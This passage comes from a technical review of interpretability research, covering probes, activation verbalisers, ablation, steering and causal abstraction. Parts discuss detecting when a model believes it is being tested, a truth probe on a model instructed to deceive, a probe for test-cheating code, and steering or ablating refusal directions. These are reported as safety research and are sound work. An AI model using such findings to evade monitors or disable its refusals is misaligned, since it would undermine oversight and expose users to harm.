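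Changes to this small part had large effects. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model output 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the output to 6. Across 50 questions that each had an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5.

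To check whether other directions would work equally well, Gurnee and colleagues also found a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations, without using the lens. They split it into a J-space part, which usually explained 10–15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when they prevented it from affecting the J-space. The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues measures a feature's share of the variation, which can therefore be a poor guide to how much the network relies on that feature.

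Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations while it processed the question that followed. When asked for the language, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the passage. The results were similar across eight passages.

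In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position in a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model still judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The researchers conclude that the J-space supports report and flexible reasoning, while "automatic" processing can bypass it.

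This boundary is not the same as the one between features that fix content and features that modulate processing. To continue a passage in Spanish, the model has to use information about the passage's language, and the swap shows that this information does not have to come from the J-space. On any theory that ties content to use, some content therefore lies outside the J-space. The researchers say that the same information was available and in use in every task. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space, but then automatic tasks would bypass it by definition.

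The J-space can also contain words for the model's own processing. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "orange", "imagine" and "thinking". The researchers take these words to represent both the imagined content and the act of imagining. But the lens gives an unstructured list, so it can't show whether "imagine" describes how the model is processing "orange" or is a second topic prompted by the instruction.

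The list also doesn't show which later components use a word. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four language tasks, but swapping it affected only two of them. The same direction fixed what the model reported but had no noticeable effect on how it continued the text.

### Activation verbalisers

An activation verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activation in sentences, which can express relations that a list of words cannot. Early methods such as Patchscopes and SelfIE insert the activation into an unmodified language model and prompt it for a description. LatentQA and the method in *Activation Oracles* (2025) train the language model to answer questions about an activation.

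Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, describe an activation without being given a question about it. As Šekrst and Geld explain, a verbaliser turns the activation h into a few short phrases, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns those phrases back into an activation ĥ. The two models train together to make ĥ as close to h as possible. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is R² computed over whole activations. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

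To get a perfect score in the cat-and-dog network, the descriptions have to distinguish all four cases, but they don't have to be true. The verbaliser could write "a cat at noon" for high gain and "a cat at dusk" for low gain, even if all the pictures were taken indoors. The reconstructor would learn this code, and a reader would mistake the gain for a fact about the time of day.

Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examined 1,517 individual claims in descriptions of activations from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. It tested a claim by reversing it and measuring how much worse the reconstruction of the activation became. It found that reconstruction can depend on a false claim. The paper calls the wording a "private code" when only the jointly trained reconstructor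 can use it.

The training data may bias the verbaliser towards content. The verbaliser first learns from activations paired with summaries of the preceding text, so it describes text by default. If an activation marked the network's own uncertainty, the verbaliser might describe it as "a passage about doubt".

Even when a method describes an activation as a mental state, the activation's role can remain unclear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to detect when a model believes it is being tested. The descriptions changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model. But Šekrst and Geld note that an activation representing only the prompt's artificial style would have passed the same checks.

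### Error rates on known answers

The simplest way to check a verbaliser is to give it activations from texts that the researchers can read. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, did this with six kinds of short text and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked about the gist and details of each text and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Three existing trained verbalisers scored between 0.42 and 0.49 overall, while the untrained methods Patchscopes and SelfIE scored 0.03 and 0.12.

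They also tested 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, which were unlike the training texts. The table includes their own method, AVPO, which reconstructs the source text and then has a separate model answer from the reconstruction.

| Verbaliser | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 100% |
| Activation Oracle | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 100% |
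| AVPO, final version | 3% | 10% | 70% |

The existing verbalisers almost always gave the patient's correct sex and a made-up name. AVPO gave far fewer made-up names, but it was no more accurate on sex than a model given no information about the patient. Zhao and colleagues used only the activation at the end of each text, which may not preserve the name. That would explain why a verbaliser can't give the right name, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of none.

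Some of the invented detail may come from the verbaliser's own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that verbalisers may need training on the same kind of data as the model they describe, as we would expect if they relied on that knowledge instead of the activation.

Verbalisers are more accurate when they only have to choose between given answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an activation oracle scored between 84 and 93 percent on three classification tasks it had not seen in training, where guessing would give 50 percent. The paper also tested free descriptions of how fine-tuning had changed a set of models, each associated with a particular word. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions that had nothing to do with that word, so a researcher who saw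 only a correct mention of it would overestimate the method.

An activation oracle also does not indicate how reliable its answer is. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating reliability on models trained to hide a secret word. When the possible answers were known in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score every candidate. A researcher could use the same procedure to compare "the text expresses doubt" with "the model is unsure", but would first need cases where the right answer is known.

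### A question about processing

Most of these tests concern a text or a hidden word. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also tested whether descriptions reveal how a model reached its answer. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark next to each correct option, followed by one with the mark next to a wrong option. When Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and checked whether the answer changed. A language model then judged, from a description of the activation at the last mark, whether the mark had influenced the answer.

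Scores on this test improved during the first 100 steps of the autoencoder's training but not afterwards. They also did not improve when Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from more layers and positions, although most other scores did. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

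The results were better for facts about the text. Qwen3-8B usually identified a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained useful information that the model did not report from the text, but that information was about content.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest, as one explanation, that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. But training can also remove information about processing from the descriptions. In another test, the model solved maths problems without writing out steps, and the researchers checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible solution method. These mentions became more common early in training and then declined, even though the reconstructions kept improving.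 A modulating feature may therefore be present in the activation even if the description does not mention it.

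## Evidence from changing activations and watching the effect

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the activation at a chosen layer, let the later layers process the changed version, and compare the output with the original. They can remove a component or direction (ablation), add a direction (steering), or replace part of the activation with its value from another input (interchange intervention). If the output stays the same, the later layers probably weren't relying on the feature. If it changes, they probably were, but the feature could still either fix what the representation is about or only modulate its processing.

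### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed an early test of this kind. They reasoned that if a language model uses a property such as part of speech to predict words, it should predict them less accurately once the property is gone. To remove a direction d of length 1 from an activation h, they compute

h′ = h − (h·d)d

so that h′·d is zero and a probe along d has nothing left to read. One direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often read the same property along another. They therefore train a probe, remove the directions it uses, train a new probe on what remains, and continue until the probes do little better than always guessing the most common label.

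Any large change to an activation could harm a model's predictions, so one control is to remove an equal number of random directions and compare the effects. Another is to give the model back the correct labels for the removed property and retrain its output step. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage.

They tested BERT, which predicted the right word about 94 percent of the time when the word was visible in the input.

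| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues saw the clearest effect when they removed part-of-speech information from BERT, which lowered its word-prediction accuracy by about 32 points. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. A probe could also detect where phrases start with accuracy well above the baseline, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across six properties, there was no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

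The result for grammatical relations is less convincing. The procedure removed 738 directions from activations of only 768 numbers, so random removal was unsurprisingly almost as harmful. BERT's accuracy at predicting a hidden word was 4.7 percent after either kind of removal. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reran the original method with broadly the same results, and also tried two methods meant to remove the target property more precisely.

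### Removing all of a property and nothing else

If an ablation leaves some of the property behind, the model may go on using it. If it removes other properties as well, they may be the real reason for a change in behaviour. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these two requirements completeness and selectivity. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.)

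Canby and colleagues measure both with separate validation probes, which they train on different data from the probes that guide the intervention. Completeness is 1 if the validation probe gives exactly the intended reading afterwards. For a removal, that means equal probabilities for every value, and for a swap it means certainty about the new value. Selectivity is 1 if the validation probe for another property gives the same reading as before. They combine the two scores as

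reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

which is low if either score is low. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is poor because it is incomplete.

BERT had to fill the gap in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door" with either "locks" or "lock". The target property was the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and the property to leave alone was the number of the nearer noun, "keys". The table gives the results for BERT's final layer.

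| Method | Change | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Swaps singular and plural, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swaps singular and plural, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, the method Elazar and colleagues used, but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundary, and it scores much better. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because we can easily imagine an English sentence with a plural subject, but not one whose subject has no number. No real input corresponds to an activation without number, so the validation probes may be unreliable on it, which may partly explain the low completeness of removal.

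No method was reliable in every layer. Non-linear swaps did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in the last three. This fits Davies and Khakzar's warning that more powerful interventions can cause more collateral damage. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a new method achieved perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and was more reliable than three older methods on all but one set of sentences.

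Like Harding's control condition, the selectivity requirement penalizes modulating features. In the cat-and-dog network, even an intervention that perfectly doubles a faint cat's gain scores only 0.89 for selectivity if the validation probe for the animal gives the same probabilities as the reader.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction as a whole can affect behaviour even if many of its parts don't. In the preprint *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to separate those parts. They instructed one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer deceptively when labelling factual statements true or false. A truth probe with direction w separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

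In terms of the autoencoder's directions dᵢ and their strengths fᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

apart from a constant. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 autoencoder features by the size of w·dᵢ, which is how heavily the probe weights each feature. They made a second ranking by how much a small change in fᵢ would alter the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The two lists had little in common. Among the top 100 features in each, only 12 were the same, although chance would give fewer than one.

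They then ablated groups of features by subtracting each feature's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped from 13 percent of answers (16 features) to 27 percent (54 features). Removing features that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The probe-only features had the larger effect on the probe's own score. When the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and measured the effect on the other half, the gap was narrower, with 12.2 percent of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5 percent for probe-only ones.

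The coherence check was whether the output was still either "True" or "False", and it always was. This rules out gibberish, but a model that answered "False" to everything would also pass. More reassuringly, removing the shared features took away only 5.7 percent of the activation's length on average and changed the model's output probabilities only slightly.

The table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five samples of 600 statements.

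| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe's list | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the sensitivity list | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The method in the first row uses both how active each feature is and how heavily the probe weights it. It flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1 percent. So the probe contained information about which features mattered, but its weights alone identified them poorly.

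*Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in four image-recognition networks. Probes did best on units that responded very differently to one class of image than to others. Removing such units often did little harm unless they were also highly active. This may be partly because ablating a barely active feature removes little. Ablation therefore tends to pick out highly active features, whichever role they play.

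Tiwari and colleagues studied only one layer, one autoencoder and one task in depth. They also tried the method on a Qwen3-8B probe for code that cheats its tests, but the autoencoder preserved only 26 percent of that probe's score. Removing autoencoder features therefore hardly affected the probe's readings of the real activations, so they drew no conclusions about the model's behaviour from this test.

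### Swapping and scaling in the cat-and-dog network

An ablation can show that a network uses a feature, which is necessary for the feature to fix content under Harding's criteria. But removing a modulating feature also changes behaviour. If a model stops refusing harmful requests after an ablation, the removed direction might have represented the harm, or it might only have lowered the model's threshold for refusing.

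Steering and interchange interventions give more to go on, because researchers can compare the direction of the change across inputs. To steer, they choose a direction d and a strength α and compute

h′ = h + αd

The same vector goes into every activation. An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use the sentence openings "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which call for "is" and "are". They run the model on both, take its activation at the same point in each, and replace the base's value along a direction d of length 1 with the source's value:

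b′ = b + (s·d − b·d)d

If d carries the number of the subject, the model should now continue the first opening with "are".

In the cat-and-dog network, the reader computes the probability of "cat" from h₁ − h₂. The table shows how different changes affect a faint cat, (3, 1), and a faint dog, (1, 3).

| Change to the activation | Cat: probability of "cat" | Dog: probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
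| None | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Set h₁ − h₂ to zero | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Set the gain to zero | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Double the gain | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Steer by (2, −2) | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| Swap h₁ − h₂ with the other animal's | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Replace h₁ + h₂ with its value at gain 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Removing the animal and removing the gain leave the reader equally undecided, so these ablations can't tell the two apart. Doubling the gain makes the reader more confident in the answer it already favoured, whereas replacing h₁ − h₂ with its value from a source input makes the reader give the source's answer. This difference separates a modulating feature from a content-fixing one, but seeing it requires testing more than one kind of input. For the cat, steering by (1, −1) has exactly the same effect on the reader as doubling the gain, but for the dog, it lowers the reader's confidence in "dog", while doubling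 the gain raises it.

The gain probe reads h₁ + h₂. In the last row, replacing that sum makes the probe indicate a high gain but doesn't change the reader's answer. A researcher who changed only the probe's direction would wrongly conclude that the gain has no effect. The real gain multiplies both h₁ and h₂, so it also changes h₁ − h₂.

A modulating feature can also change the answer by changing which content the network uses. Suppose a network receives red dots moving left and a cue that determines whether it reports their colour or their motion. In the base run, the cue is for motion and the network answers "left". If researchers replace only the cue's activations with those from a source run with green dots and a colour cue, the answer changes to "red". Red is the colour of the dots in the base run, so the new cue has changed which content is used without supplying new content about the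 dots. Researchers therefore need to check whether the new answer describes the base dots or the source dots, as well as whether the answer changed.

By this standard, the subject's grammatical number looks content-fixing in BERT. With most settings of AlterRep, accuracy at choosing the verb fell from 98.6 percent to nearly zero, which means BERT almost always chose the verb for the opposite number. If the change had only removed BERT's confidence about number, accuracy would have fallen to about chance.

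The truth-probe experiment is harder to interpret. On 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so about 12 percent of its "True" answers and 4 percent of its "False" answers changed, a less extreme imbalance than in the raw counts. The features might represent that a statement is true, or they might be a general push towards answering "True".

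The reported accuracies imply that at least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" were on true statements. That fits the first reading. It also fits the second if the instruction to deceive had already brought the model close to answering "False" on true statements, so that a small push was enough. Swapping the features' strengths between true and false statements could help decide between the two readings. A general push would be about the same for both kinds of statement, so the swap would make little difference.

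### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this comparison into a formal test. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that they think the network carries out, and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain, the algorithm abstracts the network if intervening and then applying the map always gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm:

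map(network after intervention) = algorithm after matching intervention

For the cat-and-dog network, the algorithm could have two variables, the animal A, which is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the gain G:

probability of "cat" = sigmoid(2AG)

The map computes A from the sign of h₁ − h₂ and G from the activation's length divided by √10. With a faint cat as the base and a vivid dog as the source, the algorithm predicts 0.12 after swapping A and 0.98 after swapping G. The network gives the same values when researchers change the activation's orientation to swap A or its length to swap G. In the equation, A determines which answer is more likely and G determines by how much.

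Geiger and colleagues describe a real network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The proposed algorithm first checks whether the objects within each pair match and then compares the two results. No group of individual units corresponded to these steps, but interventions in a rotated activation space had the predicted effects. On their account, the part that plays the role of "the second pair matches" has that content, provided the inputs and outputs already have content. This part also meets Harding's three criteria, because forcing it to the wrong value makes the network answer wrongly.

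The test can miss a modulating feature if researchers record only the most likely answer. In the cat-and-dog network, an algorithm without any gain predicts every answer correctly, so the missing gain shows up only in the probabilities. Arora and colleagues use a graded measure, the change in the log odds between the base's answer and the source's. Swapping the faint cat's h₁ − h₂ with the faint dog's gives a change of 4. Reducing a vivid cat's gain to 1 gives a change of 2, even though the answer is still "cat". On this scale, weakening an answer can look like going halfway towards replacing it, so researchers have to look at both the answers and the probabilities.

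### Can a flexible map fit any algorithm?

The result of the test depends on which maps researchers allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any network fits any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex, under fairly weak assumptions such as different inputs still having different activations. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, using a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The interventions gave the predicted answer 100 percent of the time, although the models could not do the task. The map must have supplied the missing computation, much as an expressive probe can learn a task that the network never performs.

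The same freedom can reverse the roles of animal and gain. A new algorithm uses only the gain and X, the odd property "faint cat or vivid dog" from earlier. At low gain it outputs "cat" if X is true, and at high gain it outputs "cat" if X is false, which is correct for all four pictures. If X stays true while the gain goes from low to high, the picture changes from a faint cat to a vivid dog, and the output changes with it. In this description, the gain helps determine what the animal is.

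Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar redescription of a small logic circuit. They accept it as an implementation in a minimal sense because it correctly predicts the effect of every matching intervention, but they deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, which is more likely if the map follows how the network works. They add that very complex maps can be hard to find in practice, although Sutter and colleagues found some.

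In the cat-and-dog network, both algorithms give the right answer at other gains too, so we can't choose between them by prediction alone. The better reason to reject X is that no part of the network computes it. With the cut-off from the earlier probe, a cat switches from X to not-X when its gain rises from 1.4 to 1.6, but nothing special happens in the reader at the cut-off. In a language model, researchers seldom know the mechanism well enough to make this argument.

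The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but this also excludes the activation's length, which encodes the gain. Suppose a researcher takes h₁ − h₂ from a vivid dog and puts it into a faint cat. The result is (0, 4), and the probability of "cat" is 0.02 instead of the 0.12 that a faint dog should get, because the swap transferred the vivid dog's gain as well as the animal. Swapping h₁ + h₂ has no effect, so a linear analysis would find a single variable for the animal and its strength together.

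Allowing maps that separate a vector's direction from its magnitude would solve this problem without permitting every possible map. But researchers can't assume that magnitude only modulates processing. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that Csordás and others trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction stored which symbol it was, and its order of magnitude stored the symbol's position. Changing the magnitude would therefore change what the network represents about the sequence. Geiger and colleagues, however, knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly.

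Even a linear method can be too flexible if it is trained to change the output. Arora and colleagues compared directions from ordinary probes with directions they trained to produce the source input's answer, a method called distributed alignment search. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the trained directions had an average effect of 9.95 on the log-odds scale, against 3.42 for probes. As a control, they trained the same methods to produce arbitrary words, such as "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". After they subtracted the effect on this control, the trained directions scored 2.48 and the probes 3.79, which shows that much of the trained directions' apparent advantage came from their freedom to force an output.

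### Dormant pathways

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised a different objection, that swapping part of an activation can change a network's answer through a pathway that is dormant on normal inputs. The network then seems to use a feature it does not use.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (p, q). The first is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 for every picture, though a later component would respond if it ever changed. The network recognises the animal elsewhere, and its final score for "cat" is

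score = r + 4q

where r, which comes from the other pathway, is 2 for a cat and −2 for a dog. Now swap the values along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, with a cat as the base and a dog as the source. The cat's activation changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the score drops from 2 to −2. The answer is now "dog", exactly as if the diagonal fixed the content. But p has no effect on the score, and q carries no information about the animal. The swap has used the difference in p to switch on q.

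In a reply, Wu, Geiger and others argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it could cover explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov's group trained and evaluated the interventions. Their first point is fair if it means that an unusual activation does not by itself discredit an experiment. Canby and colleagues' swaps can also produce activations that match no real sentence, but they are still informative about how BERT chooses a verb.

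The two-number example is still a false positive, but swapping the whole activation reveals it. If the researcher replaces the cat's activation, (1, 0), with the dog's, (−1, 0), q stays at 0, the score stays at 2, and the answer is still "cat". Since this swap has no effect, the diagonal's effect can't come from information that the network normally uses at that location.

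## Experiments that separate the two roles in trained models

A feature's role is clearest when researchers can change two features separately and measure two effects. In the cat-and-dog network, swapping the animal changes the reader's answer but not its confidence, while doubling the gain does the reverse. A difference in disruptiveness alone would not explain this double dissociation, because the more disruptive change would have the larger effect on both measures.

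Experiments on trained models rarely separate the two roles cleanly. The closest attempts compare a model's judgement of a request with its decision to refuse it, or the direction of an activation with its length.

### Harmfulness and refusal

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request, and later researchers often assumed that this direction represents harm. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so harm and refusal usually occur together, and a probe trained on typical requests could be detecting either.

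Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used cases where chat models refuse harmless questions, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", or accept harmful ones. The researchers recorded activations from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that signal the start of the model's reply. Attention gives both positions access to the entire instruction.

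At each position and layer, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for accepted harmless ones. They then scored the exceptions:

score = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless)

Here cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so a positive score means the activation is more like those for refused harmful requests. The table shows which group the exceptions resembled on average.

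| Request | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction therefore group mainly by harm, and those at the end of the prompt group mainly by refusal. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. Because cosine similarity ignores length, a change in an activation's overall size can't explain either grouping.

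### A question that reverses the reply

To test whether the model uses these differences, Zhao and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction at each position. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either one to harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction led to refusal of up to 94 percent of these requests, and adding the refusal direction led to refusal of up to 100 percent. Refusal rates alone would therefore not show that the two directions have different roles.

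The researchers therefore added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after each instruction. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A model that takes the instruction to be harmful should give the agreeable-sounding answer, "Certainly", while a model that is merely inclined to refuse should say "No".

| Instruction | Reply without steering | Steering | Typical effect on the reply |
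|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Towards harmfulness | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Towards refusal | Stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | Away from refusal | Tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from harmfulness | Changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from refusal | Stays "Certainly" |

This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but it is not a full double dissociation. The harmfulness direction affects both the model's judgement of harm and, in the ordinary task, its refusals, as one would expect if the model first represents harm and then decides whether to refuse partly on that basis. A full double dissociation would also require changing the model's judgement of harm without changing its refusals.

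The comparison is also flawed because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but the refusal direction to every token of the prompt. When they confined the refusal direction to the instruction, it had almost no effect, so part of the contrast may come from where they steered. They describe their result as an existence proof and note that larger models may differ.

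Another finding supports classifying harmfulness as content. The harmfulness directions varied more across kinds of harm than the refusal directions did. In Qwen 2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for refusal. Steering away from this harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" about all the hateful or violent instructions in the test, while steering away from the one for political campaigning did so for only 32 percent.

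### How far the separation generalises

Later work has found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in other models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the harm direction separated harmful from harmless requests best in layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing into the late layers. The two stayed nearly at right angles throughout, with a similarity of at most 0.10. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in late layers, and that the same structure appears in five model families. However, unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles, so a low similarity shows that two directions are distinct but doesn't show what either one does.

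Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the steering test in a preprint, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. The harmfulness direction flipped 33 percent of replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 23 percent from Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test that compared it with random directions at matched strength, the harmfulness direction flipped none of Llama's replies and pushed them towards "safe".

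The same preprint includes an interchange experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations within 42 pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgements. Successive swaps covered more of the directions that carry moral content. The table gives each swap's effect on the model's readings for judgement and refusal, as a share of the full swap's effect.

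| Moral directions swapped | Effect on judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping further moral content beyond the first three directions affected the judgement but not the refusal. Swapping the harmfulness direction alone gave 0.33 for refusal, about as much as any of these larger swaps. The gap between the two columns is still uncertain, since the one confidence interval the preprint reports for this contrast includes zero.

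Llama-3.1-8B did not show the gap. The swap had an effect of 0.85 on refusal and 0.79 on judgement. Ablating the refusal direction also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.60, whereas random ablations left it at about 0.75. In OLMo-3, the corresponding ablation made almost no difference to moral judgement. Whether refusal and judgement are separable therefore depends on the model.

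### Is refusal a modulating feature?

Refusal looks like a modulating feature if we consider only how the model represents harm. Steering along the refusal direction changes how the model responds to a request but not whether it classifies the request as harmful.

But the refusal direction doesn't act like a gain, which would strengthen whichever answer is already ahead. It makes the model refuse harmless requests it would otherwise accept. Its effect resembles that of adding (2, −2) in the cat-and-dog network, where both cats and dogs move towards the answer "cat". Steering away from refusal pushed the reply towards "Certainly", even when the instruction was harmless. The direction probably promotes a type of reply rather than making the model represent the instruction as harmful.

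Refusal is therefore better described as a second content, about what to do. Philosophers call this kind of content directive, like an order, rather than descriptive, like a report. Refusal fixes content for the components that choose the first words of the reply, because changing it replaces one reply with another, but it fixes no content for a component that answers questions about harm.

Harding's criterion of misrepresentation is hard to apply when a representation has directive content. When a model refuses the question about strangling options, its activation at the end of the prompt matches those for refused requests. This activation misrepresents the request if the label is "this request should be refused", but it is correct if the label is "the model is about to refuse". Zhao and colleagues' probes and steering experiments fit both labels, because under either one the direction should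 be active at the same times in an ordinary refusal.

### How normalisation hides length

The obvious candidate for a gain in a transformer is the length of an activation. But most components never receive that length directly, because the network normalises the activation before they read it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give the usual formula, called LayerNorm:

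LN(x) = γ · (x − mean of x) / √(variance of x + ε) + β

The variance is that of the numbers within one activation. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned adjustments. Doubling every number in x doubles both the top and bottom of the fraction, so the result stays the same apart from the effect of ε. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean. Apart from a constant factor and the learned weights, it amounts to dividing the activation by its length.

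Dividing by length turns the activations for a faint cat, (3, 1), and a vivid cat, (6, 2), into the same vector, (0.95, 0.32), so any component that reads the normalised activation responds to both in the same way. But in most current language models, the component reads a normalised copy and adds its output to the original running total, which keeps its length. Suppose a component adds (0, 3) in response to each cat.

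| | Running total | Normalised | After adding (0, 3) | Normalised again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint cat | (3, 1) | (0.95, 0.32) | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Vivid cat | (6, 2) | (0.95, 0.32) | (6, 5) | (0.77, 0.64) |

Before the update, the first number was larger for both cats. Afterwards, the second number is larger for the faint cat, so a later reader will classify it as a dog but will still classify the vivid cat as a cat. In general, an activation of g · (3, 1) switches from cat to dog when g + 3 is greater than 3g, that is, when the gain g is below 1.5.

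The gain made no difference to what the next component read, but it determined what a later one would read, because a longer activation needs a larger update to change its direction. A researcher who tested only the next component would wrongly conclude that length has no role. Classifying a feature as modulating or content-fixing therefore requires specifying both the component that reads the content and the layer at which it is read.

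### Rotating and stretching activations

If direction were content and length were gain, changing the length should affect how confident a model is but not which answer it prefers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* describes a test of this idea on Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers that uses LayerNorm. The researchers either stretched or shrank each activation without turning it, or turned it in a random direction without changing its length. To make the comparison fair, both changes moved the activation by the same distance δ:

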